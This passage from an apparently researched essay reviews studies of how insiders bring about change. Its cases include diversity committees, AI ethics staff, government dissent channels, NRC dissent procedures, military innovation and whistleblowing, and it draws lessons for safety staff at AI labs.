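| Networking programmes | +8% | no clear change | −9% |
| Diversity training | no clear change | −7% | no clear change |
| Rating managers on diversity | +6% | no clear change | −8% |

The changes look larger as odds than as shares of managers. At the average workplace that set up a committee, Black women went from 1.4% of managers to an estimated 1.8%, and white women from 23% to 26.2%. Even so, committees and full-time staff were the only measures followed by gains for all three groups. Training is much more popular than its results justify. It was followed by gains for none of the groups, though it did more for white women where the employer had also made someone responsible for diversity.

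Kalev and colleagues explain this with the sociologist Max Weber's idea that executives with a specialised goal should appoint specialists to pursue it. If diversity is everybody's job, managers with production quotas and financial targets will neglect it. Committees also bring together people from different departments and levels of management, much like the surgeons and residents who organised across ranks at the Advent hospital in Kellogg's study.

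Each workplace served as its own comparison, so permanent differences between tolerant and intolerant employers cannot explain the results. But a new chief executive who cared about diversity could have set up a committee and promoted more women in the same year, without the committee causing the promotions. The federal reports also put junior managers and top executives in one category, so the gains may have been mostly among junior managers.

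Outside pressure had an effect at the same workplaces. After a discrimination lawsuit, white women's odds rose by 15%, more than after an employer appointed full-time staff. Black women's odds rose by only about 4% after a lawsuit, and Black men's by about 3%.

### Procedures that judges accept as proof

The sociologist Lauren Edelman explained why an employer might create posts and procedures that achieve little. Civil rights law prohibits discrimination but leaves employers some freedom to decide how to prevent it. Many responded with grievance procedures, formal evaluations and anti-harassment policies. These are *symbolic compliance* when they show respect for the law without necessarily achieving its purpose. Edelman argued that people inside companies come to equate having these structures with complying, and that lawyers and judges then adopt the same view. Organisations therefore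 help to decide what the laws meant to regulate them require.

*When Organizations Rule* (Edelman et al., 2011) tested the argument on a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions in employment discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999. Over this period, judges increasingly deferred to employers' internal structures, and ultimately inferred from the mere presence of these structures that an employer had not discriminated. Judges were most likely to defer when plaintiffs had little clout, and when the legal theory required them to rule on something they could not observe.

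This deference seems to have helped employers. *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) found that employers were much more likely to win when judges relied on the existence of such structures without examining them. Causation could partly run the other way, since a judge who has already decided for the employer may mention its procedures to support the ruling.

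The workforce data suggest that the judges' confidence is misplaced. Kalev and colleagues counted each workplace's formal personnel policies, including written rules on hiring and promotion and regular performance evaluations. After each additional policy, the odds that a manager was a Black woman or a Black man fell by about 1.5%. The effect is small, but it counts against treating such policies as evidence of fairness.

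Regulators and courts will also have to judge AI labs on things they cannot easily observe, so they may be tempted to give a lab credit for having a safety officer or a review board. If they do, the person who holds such a post protects the company even if she protects no one else.

### AI ethics staff at technology companies

Technology companies began hiring staff to work on AI ethics after 2018, amid public anger about disinformation, privacy and biased algorithms. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) approached more than 150 people and interviewed 25, most of whom did or had done this work. Many declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements, so people still bound to their companies may have been less likely to take part.

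Engineers and product managers were mostly friendly to ethics staff. But product managers controlled the time and money, and senior leaders had set launch dates to impress investors. Teams often asked for an ethics review only after they had trained a model, when a serious objection would mean missing the date. One former employee recalled that nobody was hostile to her suggestions, but they had to get to launch. At another large company, academics had publicly criticised one part of the business several times for racial bias in its algorithms. A director in that part said he had never needed to consult the company's fairness team because each product team had its own standards and such issues rarely surfaced.

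Ethics staff also struggled because their companies expected numerical evidence. An intern at a company that made its money from user engagement had to show that the company would lose more by leaving a feature alone than by restraining it, but he never saw strong enough evidence. Engineers who agreed to test a model for fairness would ask whether it needed to score 80% or 85%, and often there was no answer. Diversity managers at ordinary employers at least had an annual count of who worked there.

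Frequent reorganisations made things worse. The same intern had three bosses in three months. Since ethics staff had little authority, they relied on personal relationships with product teams, and each reorganisation broke some of them. Companies can also disband a team, as OpenAI did in 2024 with the group responsible for controlling future, more capable models.

Ali and colleagues describe the result as decoupling. The companies had published principles and hired people to apply them, but whether anyone dealt with a problem depended on who happened to run the product. One interviewee very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and told teams she was there to help them make a better product. Another had started a company's AI ethics work but left because he expected that he would have to tell a team to cancel a launch and would have no protection if he did.

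A few interviewees, by contrast, worked at companies that required an assessment at the start of each project. A committee then had to approve any product that the assessment classed as sensitive. These interviewees generally liked the arrangement, though that does not show that it prevented harm.

Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, asked whether such work was changing products. They interviewed 26 people in the United States who worked on AI ethics or had done so within the previous three years. These staff had often created standard release processes, documentation and reusable tools, but changes to the products themselves did not reliably follow. They could persuade a product team by presenting a problem as a matter of regulation or quality, but had much more trouble with problems that were neither. This is the weakness of arguing in terms that managers already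 accept, and holding an official ethics post does not seem to remove it.

Both studies are now dated. Ali and colleagues did their fieldwork around 2022, and most of the people in the two studies worked at technology companies where AI ethics was a secondary concern. Safety researchers at a frontier lab may have scarcer skills and more prestige, and the labs promise in their safety frameworks to test models before release, which is close to the early, compulsory review that ethics staff wanted. But the labs also compete to launch products, and the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened is even harder to measure than unfairness. Finding out whether today's safety staff have more influence would require evidence about particular lab decisions.

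### What gives a post its power

How much harm someone in such a post can prevent depends largely on what happens if she does nothing. Suppose a lab wants to release a model on Friday, and its safety lead has not finished testing it. If the release needs her signature, managers have to persuade her or overrule her, and if they overrule her, they may later have to explain why. If she can only give advice, the release goes ahead unless she persuades someone to stop it. Most of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed were in this weaker position. None of the studies isolated the effect of a veto, so this conclusion rests mainly on the interviews and common sense.

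A veto is of little use if the safety lead is afraid to exercise it. Senior rank and a board committee that understands the subject may help, because they give the lead somewhere to take a dispute with the chief executive. That would fit Ellul and Yerramilli's results, although their index cannot show that this explains them.

It is also easier to demand success from a team when someone outside it can check the results. A safety lead could ask the lab to commit in advance to the test results that would delay a release, which would give her a measure similar to the diversity manager's annual count. The studies may exaggerate how much this matters, because researchers can detect a post's effects only where there is something to measure. A clear goal can also be the wrong one, as it was for the risk officers whose promise to maximise returns for a given level of risk led them toward the derivatives.

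Most of this evidence concerns the effect of the post itself, but someone considering a job offer needs to know what difference she would make in it. If a lab lets its head of testing delay a release, whoever takes the job will have that power. It is unclear how much the choice of person matters, but it could matter a great deal if *The Hazards of Expert Control* is right about the risk officers' agenda. This is a reason for a cautious person to accept a strong post that would otherwise go to someone who wants to release models faster. In a weak post, she would probably change little, and the company could still cite her appointment as evidence that it takes safety seriously.

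## Seeking change inside governments and armed forces

A company can abolish a safety post at any time. Career officials in the United States are harder to remove, because they can usually appeal against dismissal. They can also say that they serve the law or the public, whoever is in charge. Governments therefore show what insiders can do with some protection. Armed forces are a harder test, since their members have to obey orders and can reach the top ranks only by promotion.

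### Guerrilla government

The public administration scholar Rosemary O'Leary uses the term *guerrilla government* for the actions of career officials who work against their superiors' stated or implied wishes. An official might write testimony for a friendly pressure group, leak data, or carry out an order so slowly that it lapses. Most of these officials act in secret and keep their jobs.

O'Leary (2009), in *When a Career Public Servant Sues the Agency He Loves*, describes the case of Claude Ferguson, who joined the US Forest Service in 1940. In April 1970 he was running the Hoosier National Forest in Indiana when motorcyclists marked out a 100-mile course through it without permission and held a race. Ferguson filmed the torn-up trails and trampled young trees. The next year he married a colleague, stepped down at his own request and stayed on as a staff officer under his successor, Donald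 Girton.

Girton wanted to open part of the forest to off-road vehicles. According to Ferguson, nobody on the staff agreed, and when he pointed out that they had reached a consensus, Girton told them it was an "erroneous consensus". Written comments from the public ran 20 to 1 against the idea, but Girton went ahead.

Ferguson began to work around him. He submitted his professional objections through an environmental group. He also helped draft an official appeal lodged by another group, the Izaak Walton League, but did not at first reveal his role. The Forest Service started building the trails in August 1974, before answering the appeal. On 9 October, Ferguson toured them with his colleagues, told everyone that he was "professionally sick" at what he saw, and telephoned the League to offer support for a lawsuit. Four days later he showed the trails to environmentalists and reporters. The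 League sued on 19 October and attached a sworn statement in which Ferguson documented the damage. The court halted work on the trails within the week.

The Forest Service tried to transfer Ferguson to Milwaukee, suspended him, and dismissed him in February 1976, 18 months before he could retire. He stood to lose up to $300,000 in pension benefits. The local city council, a congressman and several conservation groups took up his case. At his appeal hearing that December, his lawyer invited the Forest Service's head of personnel for a walk around the block and described some of the evidence he planned to present. By the time they came back, the dispute was over, and Ferguson had his pension. In October 1977, with the League's lawsuit about to go to trial, the Forest Service said it would reconsider the policy, which it later dropped completely.

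Ferguson does fairly well on the attribution test. He objected early and specifically, and the Forest Service gave up a policy it had defended for years. But the League might have sued without him, and it had a good case, since Girton admitted that some trails departed from the plans. Ferguson's main contribution was evidence that outsiders would have struggled to collect. O'Leary relies heavily on Ferguson's own account, so Girton's reasons may have been better than they look.

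### The objection that nobody elected them

Girton told reporters that an official who feels he must criticise his employer in public should resign first. The argument for this is that voters choose the politicians responsible for the agencies and can remove them if they dislike the results, whereas nobody voted for Ferguson. His methods would also work for a forester who wanted more motorcycles, or for police officers who thought their department was too gentle with suspects. They also destroy trust inside an agency. Girton complained that his staff could hardly prepare a defence with the government's lawyers when a member of the staff had signed a statement for the other side.

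Ferguson's official duties contradicted one another. Forest Service employees were not supposed to air disagreements in the press, and another rule barred them from helping anyone bring a claim against the government. But the federal code of ethics put loyalty to country and to the highest moral principles above loyalty to any department. American judges have since narrowed constitutional protection for this kind of dissent from moderately limited to very restricted, according to *Guerrilla Statesmanship* (Newswander, 2014).

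The best defence of Ferguson is that he took the question to a court instead of settling it himself. The court had the authority to stop the trails, and it could also have ruled against him. An official who stalls a permit or loses a file makes the decision alone, and nobody can review it.

The democratic objection is much weaker at an AI lab, where nobody elected the managers either. The objection about trust still applies. Managers who suspect their safety staff of secretly helping outsiders may stop telling them about plans, and the staff will then have less chance of influencing those plans.

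### Feminists inside the US federal government

Unlike Ferguson, who found his outside allies after the dispute had begun, the feminists who worked for the federal government in the 1960s helped to create theirs. In December 1967, a *Washington Post* photograph showed Mary Eastwood picketing the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that handles discrimination complaints. The National Organization for Women (NOW) had called the protest because the commission allowed newspapers to print separate job advertisements for men and women. The caption did not mention that Eastwood worked for the government. So did many, if not most, of the picketers, including employees of the Justice Department, the Navy and the Central Intelligence Agency. Others helped plan the protest but stayed away because they feared what their supervisors might do.

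Banaszak, in *The Women's Movement Inside and Outside the State* (2010), used this episode to argue that scholars were wrong to treat social movements as outside government. She studied feminist activists who held senior federal jobs between the Kennedy and Clinton administrations, using archives and interviews with 40 of them. According to Bereni's review of the book, *The unobtrusive action of femocrats* (2011), many of these women knew one another from professional associations, and several grew closer while working on a presidential commission on the status of women in 1961. Congress banned sex discrimination at work in 1964, but officials were slow to enforce it. The women used their contacts, information and other resources to help found NOW in 1966. Many were lawyers, and they quietly started and supported the first sex discrimination cases to come before the EEOC.

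Unlike its members in government, NOW could demonstrate, talk to reporters and sue without worrying about promotion. Jo Freeman, a political scientist who was active in the movement, describes the division of labour in her review. Outsiders created visible demand for change and pressed politicians through the press and constituents. Insiders told them where to direct that pressure, found plaintiffs, wrote legal briefs that other lawyers signed, and drafted the regulations once Congress had acted. Sometimes they arranged for protesters to picket their own agencies. In 1968 the EEOC reversed its position on job advertisements.

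Banaszak distinguishes between allies and members of a movement. A politician who supports a cause to win votes will share information when it suits them, while an official who belongs to the movement will share it more freely, even when the government is hostile. This makes members more valuable to a movement than allies, and also explains why employers worry about them.

Government jobs did not make all of these women moderate. A third of those Banaszak interviewed said they were seeking radical change. Under President Reagan, whose administration opposed much of their programme, some dropped the most controversial issues for a time and worked on others that their superiors watched less closely. Some gave feminist groups arguments against policies they were officially supposed to defend. But Freeman notes that the movement achieved most of its goals before Reagan took office in 1981, under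 presidents who supported it or at least did not obstruct it. The insiders seem to have kept some influence in a hostile administration but made much less progress.

Banaszak found her interviewees by asking activists to name other activists. This works well for tracing a hidden network, but it leaves out women who joined the government as feminists and lost interest, so her study cannot show how common absorption was. Her interviewees were also unusually well educated, and only a tenth were not white. Banaszak points out that women who can get into government do not represent the whole movement, and that this affects which policies succeed. The same may be true of safety-minded staff at AI labs, who are likely to press for the measures that people like them understand best.

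### The State Department's Dissent Channel

Some agencies give dissenters an official way to reach senior leaders. The State Department established its Dissent Channel in 1971, when the Vietnam War had divided American diplomats and leaks were increasing. Any American employed directly by the department or by its aid agency can send a message through it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Department of State's "Dissent Channel"* (2017), the policy planning staff, who work for the Secretary of State, pass the message to the Secretary and a few other senior officials. The staff have two working days to acknowledge it and 30 to 60 to send a substantive reply.

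*Stifling Dissent* (2020), a study of six agencies by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), classes the State Department's Dissent Channel as a *reporting* mechanism because it makes sure that leaders hear an objection but does not require anyone to find out whether the diplomat is right. A *resolution* mechanism commits the agency to investigating the objection and reaching a conclusion. Several former State Department employees told POGO that replies to dissenting diplomats may simply restate existing policy.

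Diplomats rarely use the Dissent Channel. *The State Department Dissent Channel* (Berndt and Holzer, 2023) reports an average of almost nine messages a year between 1972 and 2017, with a peak of 33 in 1977. By 2017 the department had about 25,000 staff in its foreign and civil services. Some employees fear that using the channel would hurt their careers, and others see it as a last resort after ordinary argument has failed.

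The department keeps the messages secret, so outsiders cannot tell how often they succeed. The Congressional Research Service examined the few that had become public and concluded that they may rarely affect foreign policy. Diplomats used the channel to object to the Iraq war in 2003 and 2004, to President Obama's policy on Syria in 2016, and to President Trump's ban on travellers from seven mostly Muslim countries in 2017. About 1,000 people signed the 2017 message. None of these messages appears to have changed the policy it opposed.

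The one apparent exception is a 1992 message on Bosnia, which some people credit with starting the process that led to the Dayton peace agreement. This is weak evidence for the channel, because somebody leaked the message, so it also worked as public pressure, and the agreement came only in 1995, after the Srebrenica massacre and a NATO bombing campaign. POGO found some smaller successes. In 2013, for instance, the diplomat David Holmes complained that the department had divided responsibility for Afghanistan and Pakistan confusingly, and his message led senior officials to reconsider.

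Berndt and Holzer think the channel has more influence than this record suggests. They write that messages have prompted policy reviews, altered timetables and affected how leaders thought about the same problem years later. Holzer used to oversee the channel, and the recent messages that might support the claim are still classified. But they could be right, because the public messages are a biased sample: diplomats who are getting what they want have little reason to leak.

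Joseph Cassidy, who had worked as a diplomat for 20 years, used the channel to criticise American political strategy in Iraq about five years after the invasion. He told POGO that policy planning staff later said informally that his memo had merit, but not enough to stop "the train moving down the tracks". Leaders are much harder to persuade once they have committed themselves.

### How nuclear regulators settle a disagreement

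The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees American nuclear power plants, created a more demanding process in 1980, a year after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. An employee or contractor who thinks the agency has taken a wrong position can file a *differing professional opinion*. A panel of at least three people examines it. Where possible, its members have relevant expertise and do not work for the managers involved in the dispute, and one is supposed to come from a list the dissenter provides. Everyone first agrees on a written summary of the issues. The panel can then read internal documents and interview staff before reporting to a senior manager, who decides. An employee who loses can appeal to the agency's top career official. Dissenters can stay anonymous by letting a surrogate speak for them, and can ask the agency to publish the case.

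The agency received 28 differing professional opinions in roughly the ten years after 2004 and issued decisions on 24 of them, according to the NRC (2014). Since 2006, staff have also been able to file a *non-concurrence*, an objection to a draft decision before it becomes final. Between 2010 and 2018 they filed almost 15 non-concurrences a year, compared with just over three differing professional opinions a year. The NRC had between 3,000 and 4,000 employees in those years, so its staff filed roughly ten times as many formal objections per head as State Department staff.

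POGO found that dissents fairly often led the NRC to change or clarify its policies. In 2019 the agency rejected an employee's dissent about reactor fuel, but when he appealed, it clarified its policies and thanked him. The closest thing to a success rate comes from the NRC's own survey of dissenters, in which seven of the nine respondents said the process had added value to the final decision. But the NRC had approached only the 12 dissenters who still worked there, and anyone who had left in disgust would probably have been less positive. In a later survey, every dissenter who responded reported some harm to their work or career.

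Disagreements at the NRC are easier to resolve than those at the State Department, because a panel of engineers can often establish whether a component is likely to fail, while no panel could have established whether the United States should invade Iraq. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) recommends a resolution mechanism like the NRC's for any government project to build highly capable AI, arguing that the most important disagreements would be technical. Whether a test can detect a dangerous ability does seem to be a technical question, but how much risk is justified to stay ahead of a rival is closer to a foreign policy question. A lab could resolve every technical complaint properly and still get that question wrong.

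Delay would be another difficulty. Most differing professional opinions filed between 2005 and 2013 took 200 to 300 days, although the target was 120. An AI lab might release two or three models in that time. A non-concurrence would suit a lab better because it comes before the decision. Non-concurrences have historically taken 59 business days, but the American Nuclear Society's *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* reports that the NRC now aims to complete them in 11 to 15. Congress had told the agency to keep the effect of dissent on its schedules proportionate to the safety issue at stake. The faster reviews may also be less careful.

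### Mavericks or respected officers?

An officer who wants to fight wars in a new way has to convince superiors who rose by mastering the old way. The political scientist Barry Posen concluded that armed forces therefore seldom make major changes by themselves. His book *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), which compares Britain, France and Germany between the world wars, argues that civilian leaders force change on the military when a foreign threat grows. Civilians lack military expertise, so they sometimes get it from mavericks, officers whose ideas are out of favour in their own service.

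Stephen Peter Rosen, another political scientist, disagreed. In *Winning the Next War* (1991), he argued that mavericks achieve little because other officers do not trust them, and that peacetime change comes from senior officers who have already earned respect in the traditional way. These officers create a new route to promotion so that young officers who specialise in the new kind of warfare can reach the top.

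Posen's and Rosen's theories imply different career plans for an insider who wants reform. If Posen is right, she should develop good ideas, put up with being unpopular and look for powerful outsiders who will listen. If Rosen is right, she should become very good at what the institution already values, and speak up for junior colleagues once she has the rank.

British air defence in the 1930s is one of Posen's main examples. The leaders of the Royal Air Force believed bombers would decide the next war and wanted to spend most of their money on them. In late 1937 Sir Thomas Inskip, the minister who coordinated defence, told them to give priority to fighters. Inskip reasoned that Germany would need a quick victory, so Britain's first task was to avoid an early defeat. Fighters were also cheaper. The air staff objected, but the cabinet supported Inskip. In the summer of 1940, Fighter Command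 defeated the German air force over southern England. Posen treats Hugh Dowding, who led Fighter Command, as the maverick who gave civilians the expertise they needed.

Rosen pointed out that much of the system existed before Inskip intervened. Britain had connected observers, telephone lines and control rooms to defend London in the First World War, and RAF officers kept developing the idea afterwards. Dowding was also well established in the RAF. He was responsible for its research and development in February 1935, when the physicist Robert Watson-Watt showed that radio waves could detect an aircraft, and he supported the work that became radar. Fighter Command had existed for more than a year when Inskip intervened.

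Both accounts seem partly right. Officers and scientists had built a workable defence, but the RAF would probably have bought fewer fighters for it if ministers had not insisted. Inskip could not have created a working radar network at the end of 1937 just by ordering one.

American aircraft carriers fit Rosen's theory better. In 1921 the US Navy put Rear Admiral William Moffett in charge of its new Bureau of Aeronautics, and he ran it until he died in an airship crash in 1933. Moffett had commanded a battleship, so the officers who dominated the navy regarded him as one of their own. He wanted aviators to have equally good careers. A 1926 law reserved command of aircraft carriers and naval air stations for officers with aviation qualifications, which gave ambitious officers a strong reason to qualify. Ernest King learned to fly at 48 and went on to lead the whole navy in World War II. William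 Halsey, who became one of its best-known carrier commanders, qualified at 52.

Even here, civilians were involved. Congress passed the 1926 law after a board appointed by President Coolidge recommended the change. An army maverick, General Billy Mitchell, also played a part. He attacked his superiors so fiercely that the army court-martialled him in 1925. His campaign for a separate air force, which would have taken over the navy's aircraft, gave admirals a reason to support Moffett that had little to do with Moffett's arguments.

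Later research has not settled the disagreement between Posen and Rosen. Deborah Avant's 1993 article *The Institutional Sources of Military Doctrine* examines a case in which civilian pressure failed. President Kennedy wanted the US Army to prepare for fighting guerrillas, but the army changed very little. Its officers still won promotion by preparing for conventional war, and they could turn to Congress for support when the president pressed them. The British army, which answered to a more united government, adapted better to a guerrilla war in Malaya. Avant's comparison suggests that civilian pressure works when it affects officers' careers, a conclusion that combines Posen's argument with Rosen's.

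In *The Future of Military Innovation Studies* (2006), Adam Grissom reviewed the field and found that all of its main schools assumed change came from the top. Grissom argued that researchers had neglected changes begun by junior officers and ordinary soldiers. The older studies were therefore never designed to find out what a junior employee can do.

The carrier case also suggests that Rosen's method is slow. About 20 years passed between the creation of Moffett's bureau and the carriers' dominance of the war in the Pacific. Someone who fears a catastrophe within three years, as Christiano does, cannot plan on that timescale. But a lab could change whom it promotes much faster than a navy could, for example by choosing the leaders of its training teams partly for their record on safety.

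### Feminists in the US military and the Catholic Church

Carriers helped the navy to fight, so Moffett could argue for them in terms his colleagues accepted. Women in the armed forces were asking for something that many of their superiors did not want, and judges granted some of it. In *Faithful and Fearless* (1998), the political scientist Mary Fainsod Katzenstein compared these women with feminists in the American Catholic Church, many of whom were nuns. Both groups protested from inside old hierarchies that excluded women from the highest positions, but they did so in very different ways. Katzenstein attributed much of the difference to their unequal access to the law.

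Servicewomen could go to court. In 1973 Sharron Frontiero, an Air Force lieutenant, won a Supreme Court case over benefits for her husband, which the military would have provided automatically for a male officer's wife. In 1978 Navy women persuaded a federal judge to rule against a law that kept women off almost all Navy ships, and Congress relaxed the law that year. Women could also complain to members of Congress and to a civilian committee that advised the Defense Department on women in the services. They lobbied much as an interest group would, for equal benefits and access to particular jobs. Judges did not always help them, and in 1981 the Supreme Court allowed the government to continue registering only men for the draft.

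Nuns had no such options, because the US Constitution protects religious freedom and judges will not tell a church whom to ordain. Catholic feminists instead tried to change how Catholics thought about the church by writing, holding conferences and creating their own forms of worship. Katzenstein called this *discursive politics*. It was often more radical than the officers' efforts. Many of the women came to question the whole hierarchy as well as their exclusion from it, but the church still does not ordain women.

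Access to the law therefore seems to have made insiders more effective and more moderate. Servicewomen had reason to ask for what a judge or a congressional committee might grant, whereas the nuns had little to gain by limiting their demands. An outsider would find it hard to tell an officer who stopped making radical demands for tactical reasons from one who had come to share the military's views.

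Two institutions are too few to prove that the law caused the difference. Nuns had taken vows for life and lived in communities with other women, while officers came up for promotion every few years, and that alone might have made the officers more careful. The Vatican also regards the male priesthood as a matter of doctrine, whereas the armed forces had been giving women more jobs since the Second World War.

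Most safety-minded staff at AI labs are closer to the nuns' position. Few laws govern when a lab may release a model, so an employee who thinks a release is reckless usually has no legal rule to invoke. This could change if governments made parts of the labs' safety frameworks binding. An employee could then argue that a release would break the law, which is much easier to win than an argument about acceptable risk.

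### Conditions that recur

Researchers mostly chose these cases because something had changed, so the conditions that recur in them may be just as common in failures that nobody wrote about. This makes the few recorded failures especially useful for working out which conditions matter.

*Outside allies* were important in most of the government cases. The Izaak Walton League could sue the Forest Service without risking a job there, and NOW could picket the EEOC. The diplomats who opposed the travel ban also had plenty of outside sympathy, but their message still failed. Allies seem to help most when they can penalize the institution through a court, an election or a budget.

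*Protected careers* made it easier for people to take risks, although the protection was often incomplete. Ferguson lost his job, but his right to a hearing got him his pension back. Moffett's aviators were better protected, because their speciality now led to promotion. Kennedy's failure with the army suggests that even a president's support is not enough if officers expect a new speciality to hurt their careers.

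A *patron with rank* can protect a reformer or make the decision directly. Moffett had the rank himself, Dowding's fighters benefited from Inskip's rank, and the NRC employee won his case on appeal to a senior official. Ferguson had no such patron inside the Forest Service. He succeeded anyway because the law gave his allies a way to get past his superiors, but he lost his career. Relying on a patron is risky because patrons leave. The official who had helped create a dissent channel at the State Department's aid agency left in 2013 and was followed by a series of temporary replacements. He told POGO that the channel had probably been sidelined.

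A crisis often came before the change. Three Mile Island led to the NRC's process, and German rearmament made British ministers willing to overrule the RAF. Insiders cannot arrange a crisis, and they should be careful about claiming credit for what follows one, since the crisis would probably have caused some change without them. But they can have something ready when it comes, as Britain's air defenders did. This is less comforting for people who fear an irreversible catastrophe, because they have to hope that a smaller accident happens first and alarms people with the power to make changes.

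## Reporting wrongdoing inside and outside the institution

*Whistleblowing* is when a member of an organisation reports wrongdoing to someone who can act on it. Internal reports go to a manager, a hotline or the board, and external reports go to a regulator, a court or the press. An employee who reports that her employer is breaking the law or hiding a danger makes a more definite claim than a diplomat who uses the Dissent Channel to argue that a policy is mistaken, and more people may be able to act on it.

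Whistleblowers often report internally first and then go to outsiders. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases drawn at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. Half of these people made their first report internally, but at least 83% made their last one to an outsider.

### Noticing a problem and telling a manager

Employees come across evidence of wrongdoing at work, whereas outsiders have to search for it. At least 90% of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied worked for the organisation they reported, mostly as mid-level employees or executives. At least two-thirds made their first report within a year of discovering the problem, although many had reasons to hesitate. At least 47% stood to lose social standing, at least 43% feared retaliation, and at least 40% doubted that anyone would act. Colleagues who knew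 and kept quiet may have had the same worries, but lists of whistleblowers leave them out.

Wrongdoing is harder to recognise when the danger is a matter of probability. An accountant who finds a forged invoice knows that something is wrong, but a safety researcher who gets an ambiguous test result may not know whether she has found a serious danger or a badly designed test. Beri and Baker suggest that a government whistleblower office for AI should help employees work out whether they have reasonable grounds for a report.

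Telling a manager is usually the easiest way to report a problem, but it is hard to study because a manager who fixes the problem may leave no record of the conversation. *Paper Versus Practice* (Soltes, 2020) cites a figure from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, that 83% of the people who brought it allegations had already raised them internally. This figure doesn't measure how often internal reports fail, because employees whose managers listened had no need to contact the SEC.

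### What hotlines achieve

Since 2002, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act has required public companies in the United States to give employees a way to report accounting problems anonymously. Most companies use a telephone or web hotline. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) uses data from the largest hotline provider on nearly two million reports to more than 1,000 companies. The data include the type of each report and how managers handled it, but not what the employee wrote.

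Personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination made up 54.9% of the reports. Another 15.7% concerned business integrity, including bribery and false records, and 8.1% concerned workplace safety. Only 0.7% concerned accounting, the subject for which Congress had required the hotlines.

Companies that received more internal reports went on to have fewer government fines and major lawsuits, and paid smaller amounts. The difference seems moderate. In *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, a summary of an earlier version of the study, Stubben and Welch reported that companies whose hotline use was one standard deviation higher had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4% less in settlements.

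Companies with busy hotlines may face fewer lawsuits because managers hear about problems early enough to fix them. As with cautious banks and their risk officers, good management could also explain both. In the earlier version of the study, companies with busy hotlines were also older, more profitable and, in a subsample, better governed. But companies with more wrongdoing should get more reports and more lawsuits, which would hide some of a hotline's benefit. The study is therefore decent evidence that a large number of reports is not a bad sign, and weaker evidence that hotlines prevent lawsuits.

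Some hotlines barely function. Soltes tested them by contacting nearly 250 companies about four cases of alleged misconduct, involving manipulated accounts, bribery, harassment and discrimination. A fifth of the companies had at least one obstacle to reporting, such as a disconnected telephone line or bounced emails. About 10% did not respond promptly.

Even a working hotline can be useless if nobody acts on the reports. Wells Fargo, which had the highest score for risk management in Ellul and Yerramilli's sample of banks, received many hotline reports that staff were creating fraudulent customer accounts. According to Soltes, its officers did not follow them up. Companies still have a reason to keep a hotline, because prosecutors consider whether a company has one when deciding how to charge it. Edelman found the same problem with employers' grievance procedures.

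A hotline is most likely to help when senior managers do not know about the problem and would want to stop it. A chief executive may be glad to learn that a regional office is paying bribes. But if she already knows that a new AI model might be dangerous and has decided to release it, another report will do little unless it also reaches directors who can overrule her.

### Who exposes large frauds

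*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) studied how frauds become public at American companies with more than $750 million in assets. It started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits from 1996 to 2004 and excluded small companies, dismissed cases and suits that looked frivolous, which left 216 alleged frauds. Most of the companies settled without admitting wrongdoing, so some of the cases may have involved negligence or honest mistakes.

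They then read about 800 news articles on each case to identify who first prompted its exposure. Employees did so in 17% of cases, the media in 13%, and regulators outside the financial markets in 13%. Auditors, whose job is to check company accounts, did so in 10%, and the SEC in only 7%.

These figures depend on who counts as the whistleblower. Newspapers called Sherron Watkins, an Enron executive, the whistleblower in that case, but Dyck and colleagues credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* because its reporting started the scandal. They credited the media only when a story did not attribute its information to a source. Some of those journalists may have had secret help from employees, so the 17% credited to employees is probably too low.

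The media's share rose to 24% when Dyck and colleagues gave more weight to frauds with larger fines and settlements. Journalists therefore seem to matter most in the biggest cases. They also have a career incentive to pursue these cases, since those who broke such stories were more likely than comparable colleagues to move to a better job.

### What happens to people who report externally

In 82% of the cases with a named employee, the employee alleged that they were dismissed, forced to resign or given significantly different duties for exposing the fraud. Writers on whistleblowing often quote this figure, but Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) point out in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* that it is based on only 17 people. It also leaves out the 45% of employee-exposed cases in which employees did not identify themselves individually, which presumably made retaliation less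 likely.

Dey and colleagues had a much larger sample because they used lawsuits under the False Claims Act. This law lets a private person who knows of fraud against the federal government sue on its behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. They obtained a list of more than 5,000 such lawsuits from 1994 to 2012 and collected information on up to 1,168 employees who had brought them.

Most of these employees said their company had ignored the problem when they raised it. They reported an internal investigation in only 6% of cases and an attempted cover-up in 10%. More than a third said the company had fired them, and about 16% described harassment. Only 21% of the cases involved no retaliation.

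The longer-term consequences were milder. Dey and colleagues found career histories for 89 whistleblowers on a professional networking site. On average, the whistleblowers found new work within about a year, and 52% moved to a job that was as good or better. But people whose careers collapsed may be less likely to keep an online profile, so this small group could be unusually successful.

To estimate the financial cost, Dey and colleagues compared each whistleblower with someone of the same sex and similar age who had held a similar job at the same company. In the long run, the whistleblowers' annual income was about 8.6%, or $6,500, lower. This estimate is rough because the researchers could not see anyone's pay and instead used the median income of each person's neighbourhood. Someone who took a large pay cut but kept her house would appear to have lost nothing.

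Beri and Baker found retaliation in 57% to 67% of the 30 whistleblowing cases they studied, and damage to the whistleblower's career in 43% to 57%. Four whistleblowers received death threats. In 17% to 30% of cases, whistleblowing helped the person's career. The percentages are ranges because the record is incomplete.

AI researchers have more money at stake than most of these people. Their skills may help them find other work, but Beri and Baker note that the AI industry is close-knit, so many of a whistleblower's possible employers and friends might know what she did.

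### Why lawsuits exaggerate internal failure

The finding that companies investigated only 6% of reports probably understates how often internal reporting works, because people rarely sue over a problem that their employer has fixed. Suppose 100 employees report fraud to their managers, who deal with 70 of the reports and ignore 30. If three of the ignored employees then sue, all three lawsuits will describe an internal failure, although internal reporting worked 70% of the time. Dey and colleagues state that they could not see complaints that stayed inside a company.

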